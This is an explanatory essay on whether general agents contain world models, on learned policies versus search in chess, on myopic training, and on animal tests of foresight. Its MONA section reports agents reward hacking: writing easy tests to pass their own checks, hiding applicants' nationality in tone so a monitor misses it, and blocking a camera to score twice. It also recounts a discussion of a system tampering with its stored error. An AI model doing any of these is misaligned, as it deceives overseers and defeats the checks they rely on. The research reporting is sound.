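The robot with the charger had a single goal, so it only had to press whichever button worked better. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their paper, *General agents contain world models* (which also appeared as *General agents need world models*), gives a method for extracting this model just by watching which actions the agent chooses.

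### Goals made of subgoals

Richens and colleagues treat the environment as a *controlled Markov process*, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state. These probabilities never change and depend only on the present state and action. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can always detect which state it is in.

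The simplest goal is to reach a particular state or take a particular action now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several such goals in order, and the number of subgoals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*, written *n*. A robot that has to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger has a goal of depth three. A goal can also include alternatives. A maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

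The agent can do worse than the best possible agent, but its *failure rate*, δ, limits how much worse. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve some goal 80 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The main theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, and that it never chooses at random.

### Making the robot bet

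Suppose that pressing red in the first room takes the robot to the charger room seven times in ten, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press red now and succeed if its next ten presses of red in the first room take it to the charger room at most six times, or it can press blue now and succeed if those ten presses of red take it there more than six times. The first press only records which outcome the robot is betting on.

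"More than six" has a 65 per cent chance, so a competent robot presses blue. When the observer changes the threshold to seven, the robot presses red, because "at most seven" has a 62 per cent chance. A perfect robot would switch at seven only if the red button's true probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 presses instead of ten, the robot would switch at 70, and the range would shrink to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

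After choosing, the robot only has to keep returning to the first room and pressing red. It has no time limit and can always get back, so its chance of success depends only on the red button. The observer can therefore measure one probability at a time until the model is complete. With 100 presses, about seven questions are enough for each probability, because each answer can halve the range of possible switching points.

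An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place. If δ is 0.1, it must still switch at seven in the ten-press version, because the wrong choice at six or seven would give it less than two-thirds of the best chance. If δ is 0.5, it can make either mistake and switch anywhere from six to eight. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the observer's estimate of a probability *P* is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

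Each press of red accounts for two subgoals, and the initial choice for one more, so 25 presses make a goal of depth 51 and 100 presses make one of depth 201. For a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate | Depth 51 | Depth 201 | Depth 20,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0.016 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must therefore contain an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on very deep goals. Keeping to it is hard because small faults compound. If an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best agent to achieve each subgoal, its chance of achieving them all falls below a tenth of the best agent's after about 230 subgoals.

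In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that some agents can't keep to any fixed failure rate at every depth. Their result covers imperfect agents that never choose at random and consider only the current state and the goal. Such an agent can't even press red in a room and then blue when it returns, because it keeps no record of having pressed red. The result doesn't rule out the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem, which can use their whole history. But it makes "every goal up to depth *n*" look like a strong assumption.

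The guarantee is also weak for rare events. Suppose a button has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the robot. At depth 201 with a failure rate of 0.1, the guarantee allows an error of slightly more than 1 percentage point, so the robot could meet the standard without any information that the button is dangerous.

### Goals that end after one step

The observer learns how well the red button works only because the robot has to consider pressing it many times. Richens and colleagues' second theorem is about *myopic* agents, defined as agents that pursue only goals they must achieve at the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, an observer can't use its policy to narrow down any transition probability.

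A myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead immediately to the states it wants. If it has to choose between a red button and a blue one, it should press red whether red works 90 per cent of the time and blue 80 per cent, or red works 2 per cent of the time and blue 1 per cent. The proof uses a simpler case, in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't rule out any set of probabilities by watching the agent.

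The policy still contains some information. An observer who knows that one button is better can learn which one from a perfect agent's choice, just as they could from the optimal policy for a single goal. But an agent could make all these comparisons correctly without containing enough information to predict how often anything will happen.

### Trying the method on simulated agents

To test their method, Richens and colleagues used a simpler bet, between a run of successes and a run of failures. If red works seven times in ten, the chance of three successes in a row is 34 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single failure. The chance of four successes in a row is 24 per cent. A perfect robot would therefore bet on three successes but not on four, and these two choices alone show that red's probability of working is between 0.68 and 0.72.

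The test environment had 20 states and five actions, and each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. The agents learned about it from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. Richens and colleagues trained ten agents for each amount of experience and calculated the average error in the probabilities they recovered.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
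|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals. The error fell roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was no more than 0.04. Asking the same agent about deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error, presumably because what remained came from the agent's own mistakes.

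Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Yet the recovered models were fairly accurate. Both can happen because a small error in an agent's estimate can make it choose the wrong bet on a long run. Suppose an agent estimates the red button's chance of success at 0.75 when it is really 0.7. The agent will bet on 100 successes in a row rather than 21 failures in a row, although the failures are about 30,000 times as likely. Its failure rate on that goal is almost 1, but even the best agent would almost never achieve it.

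A more serious limitation of the experiment is that its agents were planners, which learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to work out their bets. The results show that an observer can recover such a model without looking inside the agent, but not that agents trained without an explicit model develop one anyway. The case for that still depends on the theorem.

### Agents that act at random or in the dark

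*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The extension requires a failure rate below a half, because an agent that tosses a coin before every bet succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. Its guarantee is also weaker than the original theorem's. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 presses, the largest error is 0.079 instead of 0.053.

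Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. "At most six successes in ten presses" covers 848 orders of success and failure, and the original proof counts each one as a separate alternative. A bet between one run of successes and one run of failures has only two alternatives. If the agent never chooses at random, these bets also make the error shrink faster as the goals get deeper, roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

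The extension to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings is stranger, since it applies even to a robot in complete darkness. The robot can place the right bet and then press buttons at random. Without a time limit, it will eventually press red in the first room often enough to settle the bet, even though it can't detect this. Cifuentes points out that moving at random is optimal for these goals, and that the robot only has to get the arithmetic of the bet right.

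That is also true with the lights on. The goals in the proof test whether an agent can judge odds, but hardly test whether it can find its way around. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow. It certainly fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes and every state looks the same, because the best policy then doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

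*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using bets about future observations. The agents may act at random and need to do well only on average. A simple bet on whether something will happen shows only whether its probability is above or below a half. The observer can learn more by letting the agent choose between that bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced from 5 to 95 per cent, a perfect agent's choices give the probability to within five percentage points.

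Nayebi also observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. For example, an agent that is good at kitchen tasks need not contain a model of the garage. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that if an agent plans well with a limited set of actions, its policy encodes a partial world model that covers those actions.

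Lu and colleagues go further by assessing one transition at a time. They argue that success often depends on a few steps, such as logging in to a website, and that a bad model of everything else may do no harm. In their method, deeper goals remove only part of the error. With a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the guaranteed bound on the error never falls below about 0.03. The procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so people can use it to check an agent against a world they already understand, but not to learn how an unfamiliar world works.

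### When the world changes

An agent may also have to pursue the same goal in altered surroundings. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate *causal* model, which includes what causes what. The proof again uses the points where the agent switches its decision.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a barometer reads low exactly when rain is coming. A commuter thinks getting wet is one and a half times as bad as carrying an umbrella, so an umbrella is worth carrying only when the chance of rain is above two-thirds. If a prankster jams the barometer at "low" on a random fifth of all days, a low reading means rain five times in six, and the commuter should take the umbrella. If the prankster jams it on four-fifths of days, a low reading means rain only five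 times in nine, and the commuter should leave the umbrella at home.

A commuter who always decides correctly will stop taking the umbrella when the prankster jams the barometer on half of all days. An observer who knows about the barometer and the commuter's preferences can use this to work out how often it rains. To choose well, the commuter also has to treat jamming the barometer as having no effect on the weather. Someone who had learned only that low readings and rain go together would keep taking the umbrella.

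Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, and so must know roughly how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control is impossible without "understanding", by which they mean a learned causal model.

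However, the theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent decides well after every change of a certain kind to any relevant part of the environment, although the agent may be told what has changed. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge. Their proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

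Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a changed world requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world. A robot with goals that involve both the barometer and the rain needs to know how the two change over time. It needs to know which causes the other only if someone might interfere with one of them.

### "The world is its own best model"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite view in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). He rejected the usual robot design, in which separate parts process information and pass descriptions of the world to one another. He built robots out of simple activities that ran in parallel, each connected directly to sensors and motors. One activity might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. These robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision.

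Richens and colleagues sum up Brooks's position as saying that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a chair doesn't need to store the chair's position, and the stored position would be wrong as soon as someone moved the chair. On this view, all intelligent behaviour could come from continually sensing and acting. Richens and colleagues think their theorem rules out building general agents this way, because an agent can't become good at a wide range of deep goals without learning a model, whether or not its designers wanted one.

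The theorem doesn't apply to the office robots. A robot that avoids obstacles and wanders has very few goals, and it never has to bet on how often a door will be open. Its success in an office is compatible with the theorem, but is only weak evidence that the same design would work for an agent with thousands of goals.

Brooks's approach also depends on consulting the world, which the bets prevent. If the robot could press red 100 times before betting, it could count the successes and then choose well without having started with a model. In the theorem, though, its first action is the bet. This is a reasonable test of an agent that must act correctly the first time, but less so of one that can experiment.

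Even an agent that experiments has to remember something. Suppose two cities contain identical-looking junctions, and the airport is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A driver who isn't told which city this is must pick up a clue on the way and remember it at the junction. Yamin and colleagues proved more generally that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does well enough in both must have different memories in that state. The driver needs to remember only one bit, which is far less than a model of either city. Yamin and colleagues can recover the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory only if that memory also holds enough information to estimate how well each action would do on a set of extra test goals.

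Brooks's position was less extreme than the slogan. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later passage in which he called it invalid to criticise him for allowing no representation at all. He accepted "representations which are partial models of the world" but objected to the detailed, objective models of traditional AI and to explicit goals inside the machine. The later theorems also require only partial models, covering whatever the agent's goals test, so the two sides are closer on this point than they first appear.

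### A model that nobody consults

The more important question is whether an agent that contains a world model uses it to predict anything. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a table with one row for each threshold from 0 to 100 presses. The rows up to 69 list the blue button and the rest list the red one. An observer can work out that the red button works about 70 per cent of the time by finding the row where the button changes. The robot only looks up the row for its current goal and presses the button listed there.

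This robot has a world model, because it contains the information the theorem requires. But it doesn't have foresight, because it never uses that information to predict what the red button will do. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "world model" itself. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues define the term exactly, as an estimate of the transition probabilities with a limited error. That makes their claim much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, since a rule that does the same thing in every state no longer counts as a model.

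A table is a realistic design only when there are few goals. The robot's world has two rooms and two buttons, which make four combinations of room and button. A subgoal can be any non-empty set of these combinations, to be achieved now, next or eventually, so there are 45 possible subgoals. They make about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ sequences of ten, even before the observer offers alternatives. That is too many rows for an engineer to write or a robot to learn by trial and error. Storing the four probabilities and calculating each answer when needed would take far less space.

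This makes it plausible that an agent with very many goals uses its model to predict, although the theorem doesn't prove it. A learned policy might find other shortcuts, such as rules of thumb that give good answers for whole families of goals. A robot that calculates its answers makes the same choices as one that looks up the same answers, so evidence about prediction has to come from inside the agent.

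## How does a learned policy differ from a planner?

A planner and a learned policy may choose the same actions, but they do most of their computing at different times. A planner works out what to do at the time it has to act, while a learned policy relies on search or trial and error that happened during training.

Suppose a delivery company's navigation software takes ten seconds to plan a van's route back to the depot. The company uses it to plan a million trips from different places, then trains a neural network to give the same directions. Planning those trips takes about 116 days of computing, but the trained network gives directions in a thousandth of a second. If training the network takes little computing, the company makes up the 116 days after about another million trips.

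Machine-learning researchers call this *amortised optimisation*, because it spreads the computation needed for a search over many later uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives a case where solving 1,024 related problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. After training, most such networks don't use the objective, the formula that scores a solution. They tend to work best when the solutions are predictable and the problems don't vary too widely.

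In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge (2022) contrasts this with *direct optimisation*, which searches for an answer to the case at hand. Given more time, a direct optimiser can search further and may find an answer unlike any it has produced before. A learned policy can only generalise from its training, and Millidge doubts that today's networks can do so accurately in situations very different from their training examples.

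If the company moves its depot, it only has to give the planner the new address, but the network keeps directing vans to the old one. If a bridge closes, someone can delete it from the planner's map, but the network needs new examples for every trip that used the bridge. The company could have made the destination one of the network's inputs, but the network would then have needed many more examples. *orthogonality is expensive* describes this as a trade-off between efficiency and generality.

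Many systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searched ahead but used trained networks to suggest moves worth examining and to judge positions without playing them out.

### Grandmaster chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of a chess engine's search a network could learn. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, to score every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would take 24 years to compute one at a time.

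Ruoss and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the scores. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To play, it scored each legal move and chose the one with the highest score, without working through the opponent's possible replies. Against people on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

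The same network reached a rating of only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People and programs also rarely play each other there, so the two ratings may not be comparable.

The network also had some help from a planner, Stockfish. Stockfish scored every forced win at 100 per cent, so a mate in three scored the same as a mate in five. Because the network also had no record of its earlier moves, it could switch between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when all five scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish's scores agreed.

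A tournament between programs showed how much search adds to a network. It included AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same approach. Each has a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which evaluates positions. The value network can choose a move by evaluating the position that each legal move would produce, which amounts to looking one move ahead. With 400 simulations, each program uses both networks to explore possible continuations.

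| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search raised the rating of AlphaZero's policy network by 693 Elo points and Leela's by 566. At those differences, the program with search would score about 98 per cent against the policy network alone for AlphaZero, and about 96 per cent for Leela. Comparisons between programs are less reliable, because their training differed and some used the history of the game.

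In this tournament, the 270-million-parameter transformer was rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish used to train it was rated 2711, so Stockfish would take about 91 per cent of the points in games between them. Stockfish's rating rose to 2935 when it had about the same total time per position but could concentrate it on the promising moves.

Searchless play improved further that year. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) adapted the transformer to the way chess pieces move. Their network reached 2347 by evaluating each position once, using about a thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network. When it looked one move ahead, it reached 2385.

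Monroe and Chalmers's network could also judge some positions better than a long search. In one game Leela had built a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break down. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as an easy win for itself, and it kept doing so for more than 100 moves. The network correctly favoured a draw and put 92.8 per cent of its weight on the only move that secured one. Searching further ahead probably helps little when nothing in the position is going to change.

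### Has the foresight gone, or moved?

In these experiments, much of the foresight came from the search used to produce the training data. Stockfish had searched ahead from every training position, and the network learned to predict the results. Monroe and Chalmers trained their network on 500 million games in which an older network had searched 600 positions per move. AlphaZero had no outside teacher, but its search chose better moves than its network did alone, so the network could learn from the search and then guide a better search.

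Ruoss and colleagues' network also retained some foresight. It predicted the chance of winning after each move and chose the move with the highest, so it compared consequences with a target, but it didn't produce the sequence of moves that would justify its prediction. A network trained only to name Stockfish's preferred move is closer to pure habit. A small one solved 65.7 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 83.3 per cent for a network of the same size that scored moves, though Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of that gap to the larger number of scores available for training. Even naming a move may involve prediction, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks.

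However, a policy can become good without a teacher that has foresight. The simulated agents that evolved to find a hidden goal in a square arena learned from results alone. In chess, an engine that could look ahead made learning much easier, because the engine could score every move before the game ended.

### Storing an action for every situation

Planning everything in advance is an older idea than these networks. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed giving a planner only a goal and having it produce a *universal plan*, which contains a reaction to every anticipated situation. Schoppers imagined a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocked them down. With a universal plan, the robot could carry on from whatever arrangement the baby left.

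Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that the plan would be far too large. A robot with *n* sensors, each reading 0 or 1, can be in 2ⁿ situations. With 30 sensors there are about 1.07 billion, and the plan must include a choice for each, even if the only options are "act" and "wait".

Ginsberg also considered storing the plan as a circuit of simple logic gates instead of a table. He compared the number of different circuits one could build with a given number of gates to the number of possible plans. Any circuit with a million gates can be described in about 44 million bits. A plan for 30 sensors can be any string of 1.07 billion answers, so circuits with a million gates can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. By this count, a typical plan needs about 20 million gates with 30 sensors and about 10¹⁶ with 60.

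The argument is weak because it is about typical plans. A typical plan in this sense is a random list of answers, and nobody wants a robot that behaves at random. If a thermometer's reading has 30 binary digits, a heating controller also has a billion possible inputs, but the rule "switch on below 20°C" needs fewer than 200 gates. Schoppers's defence relied largely on this point, that real planning problems have structure.

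Ginsberg knew that some plans are compact, but thought Schoppers had to show that useful ones usually are. He gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 arrangements. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), in the same issue of the magazine, described a system called Blockhead that solved the problem efficiently.

A short rule can cover every arrangement of the blocks. If a block is in the way, either on the next letter needed or on the finished part of the stack, the robot puts it on the table. Otherwise, it adds the next letter to the stack. But the robot must be able to tell which letter comes next and what is in its way. Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution succeeded only because its designer added sensors that reported almost exactly this. So part of the dispute was whether working out "the next letter" counts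 as sensing or thinking.

*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) points out that a complete universal plan is easy to produce if either its size or its running time is unlimited. The robot can store the right action for every situation if it has unlimited space, or store a short planning program and rerun it before every action if it has unlimited time. Making a plan that is both small and fast is difficult.

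Chess networks approximate a universal plan, which gives a move for every position. Ginsberg used chess to illustrate how hopeless such plans were, because moving one piece by a square can completely change the best move. He was right that a perfect plan for chess is out of reach, but a network with 270 million parameters approximates one well enough to beat most people.

He also accepted that robots could prepare for all reasonably likely situations, and that approximate plans suited tasks such as video games. But he still objected that a robot with a fixed plan can't do better by thinking for longer. The chess results support this, since a policy network plays no better with an extra minute, whereas adding search can raise its rating by hundreds of points.

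### Ruling out a table

*Ruling out lookup tables* (Harwood, 2025) shows that someone who watches a system and also knows the size of its program can sometimes rule out a stored table, though watching alone isn't enough.

Suppose a program is a million bits long and seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever string it receives. A table would need an entry for every input and every output. Even after compression, telling *m* different entries apart takes about log₂ *m* bits for each, so the table needs at least *m* log₂ *m* bits, which reaches a million when *m* is about 63,000. That is about 31,500 inputs and their outputs, so if the program answers that many different inputs correctly, each with a different output, it can't be storing them all in a table.

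The same comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the chess network did more than memorize scores. Ruoss and colleagues sorted their 15.3 billion scores into 128 bands, so writing them all out at seven bits each takes 107 billion bits. The largest network's parameters take up about 8.6 billion bits when stored at 32 bits each. However, the scores would compress and the network doesn't reproduce all of them exactly, so its success in unfamiliar positions is better evidence.

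Commenters on Harwood's post objected that there is no sharp line between calculating an answer and looking it up. For example, a program that finds the square of a number's last digit might calculate the digit, then look up its square in a ten-row table. Harwood agreed that such hybrids exist but argued that this program still captures something about the problem that a list of every number and its answer would not.

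*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* rules out a lookup table by considering performance in a growing environment instead of limiting the policy's size. Suppose a driver has a table for every junction in the old town and goes straight on everywhere else. As the city grows, new trips start and end outside the table, and on those the driver does no better than someone who always goes straight on. A policy whose success keeps growing faster than that of any single fixed action must therefore use a pattern common to its situations. The thermostat uses such a pattern without predicting anything, so ruling out a table isn't enough to show that a system plans.

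### How habits become far-sighted

A learned policy can account for distant consequences without predicting them if those consequences affected its scores in training. Suppose a driver can turn towards a bridge or a ring road. Reaching the bridge takes 5 minutes, but a queue there makes the rest of the trip take 40. Reaching the ring road takes 10 minutes, and the rest takes 15. Training that scores the first turn only by the time to the next road favours the bridge, while training that scores it by the whole trip favours the ring road, which takes 25 minutes instead of 45. After enough trips scored the second way, the policy turns towards the ring road without predicting the queue, because earlier versions of it took the bridge and scored worse for the delay.

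In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, designers choose a discount factor that sets how much future rewards count. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for 35 per cent of its value, and one 50 steps away for about half a per cent. With a factor of zero, only the immediate reward counts, so the training is myopic.

Imitation can fail to produce this kind of far-sightedness. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which a player chooses a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Starting with a diamond and choosing a heart later always loses. The best first move is therefore a diamond.

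Now suppose a model learns from people who play at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually make a wrong move later, while those who start with a heart win half the time. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model that imitates winners will do so two-thirds of the time. It chooses its first move as if a random player would make the later ones, even though it would itself follow a diamond with two more and win.

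Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the model on its own games fixes this. In the first set of games, it starts with a diamond a third of the time and always wins when it does. Those games make up half of its wins, so after retraining it starts with a diamond half the time. Further rounds raise this to two-thirds, four-fifths and eight-ninths. A planner would have found the answer immediately by working backwards from the three diamonds.

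### Partial agency

Training can also leave out consequences, either on purpose or because of how it works. Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) is about systems that pursue a target through some of their effects on the world while ignoring others.

Suppose a program forecasts traffic on a bridge, and drivers read its forecasts. A false warning on Monday would lower that day's score by one point, but it would scare drivers away and make Tuesday's traffic so easy to predict that Tuesday's score would rise by five. Reinforcement learning that added up both days' scores would encourage the false warning. *Supervised learning*, which corrects each forecast using only that forecast's error, would discourage the warning on Monday. On Tuesday it would strengthen whatever predicted the light traffic, but it would give no credit to the warning that caused it.

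The program might still learn the trick by chance, if the same internal patterns both gave the warning and benefited from it. But other patterns could predict the quiet bridge equally well without having caused Monday's error, and Demski expects them to replace the ones that did. The program would then fit its forecasts to the traffic without trying to influence the traffic, which is what people want from a forecaster.

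Demski had long assumed that powerful systems would tend towards "full agency", using every available channel to get what they want. *Partial Agency* suggests that ignoring some channels may be the normal result of learning. A system learns by facing similar situations repeatedly, so its training must somehow divide experience into episodes, and effects that cross from one episode to another get little or no credit. Demski calls these ideas very rough intuitions and says the distinction between partial and full agency is probably confused.

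In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that myopic training might still produce a system with its own goal, such as making the recorded error small. If capable enough, it could tamper with the computer that stores the error while answering a single question, without planning across episodes. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer and training should find simpler goals first. Wei Dai replied that the simpler goals would score worse if training continued for long enough. Nobody settled the question, but training a system to ignore later questions doesn't guarantee that it won't tamper with how its current answer is scored.

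### Taking foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train agents myopically to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Reward hacking is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps, because an early step may look harmless or may interfere with later checks.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval is a training method that rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what the step leads to. An agent can therefore learn steps that help much later, but only if the overseer can see why they might.

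In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got one score for whether the tests were correct and another for how many of them the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored high even though its programs were poor. With MONA, it got lower scores but wrote better programs, as judged by tests it hadn't written. Both methods scored the model in the same way, but in MONA the second score could no longer reward the choice of easy tests.

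In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, but wrote that the margin needed "careful consideration" when the same applicant was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. With MONA training, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

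Farquhar and colleagues think the first model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model *for* mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it.

The third experiment used a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned one point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost a hundredth of a point for each step. The game ended when the camera detected a box going in, so an agent could score twice only by first blocking the camera's view with a box. The second point offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents that took enough future rewards into account learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's judgements, the fully myopic agent performed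 less reliably. Letting it count a few more steps of reward restored good performance without leading it to block the camera, even when the errors were large.

The overseer's approval must be a prediction, though. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with the actual result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent soon learned to use its tone to pass the nationality to the copy, because this now raised its immediate reward.

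MONA removes one incentive for cheating across multiple steps, but an agent that learned to do this elsewhere may keep doing it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, or stop an agent from misleading the overseer about what a step will achieve.

The agent also loses the chance to learn good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. Because of this drawback, and because people could still catch most reward hacking by other means, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025.

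## How can experiments on animals and people separate foresight from habit?

Moving the delivery company's depot would show whether its directions came from the planner or the trained network. Psychologists test animals and people in much the same way. They train a behaviour, change something it depends on, and see whether the behaviour adjusts before the animal or person can learn from new results.

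### Belief and desire

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains that the action must depend on knowledge of what it causes (often called the belief criterion) and on how much the outcome is worth to the animal now (the desire criterion). A rat pressing a lever for food meets both if it presses because it knows that pressing produces the food and it wants the food now. If the sight of the lever simply triggers the press, the action is a habit, though it looks the same as a goal-directed one as long as nothing changes.

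To test for belief, a researcher breaks the link between the action and the outcome, for example by giving the rat food at least as often when it leaves the lever alone. To test for desire, the researcher makes the food unwanted while the rat is away from the lever, then watches whether it still presses. The desire test is usually better evidence of foresight. After the researcher breaks the link, the rat experiences the new arrangement as it presses, so a rat acting from habit will also stop eventually. In the desire test, the researcher can offer the lever without food, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

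Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food by injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

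When the lever came back, it no longer produced food, and the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less than the others. Pressing the lever had never brought them a food that disgusted them, so they must have combined what they had learned at the lever with what they had learned away from it. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and later tests showed that their aversions were about equally strong. Adams and Dickinson got the same result whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or in alternation.

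Later experiments made the test harder to interpret. In several, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and became ill once after drinking it, but they kept pressing as much as before until they tasted it again. Balleine and his co-workers concluded that the rats had to taste the sugar water to discover that they no longer liked it. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore foresee the sugar water without yet knowing that the taste will disgust it.

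Automatic behaviour can also be mistaken for foresight. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 rats to perform a sequence of two actions for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Rats that fell ill straight afterwards later did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action as well. They think that actions close to a reward partly reflect a more automatic kind of learning, in which cues that come with the reward make an animal more or less eager to act. A drop in those actions is therefore weaker evidence that the animal is thinking about consequences.

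### Does practice turn foresight into habit?

In 1982 Adams let rats press a lever for food either 100 or 500 times, then made the food unwanted. The rats with 100 presses then pressed less, but those with 500 pressed just as much as rats that still liked the food. By this test, practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit, much as training can store the results of a search in a network.

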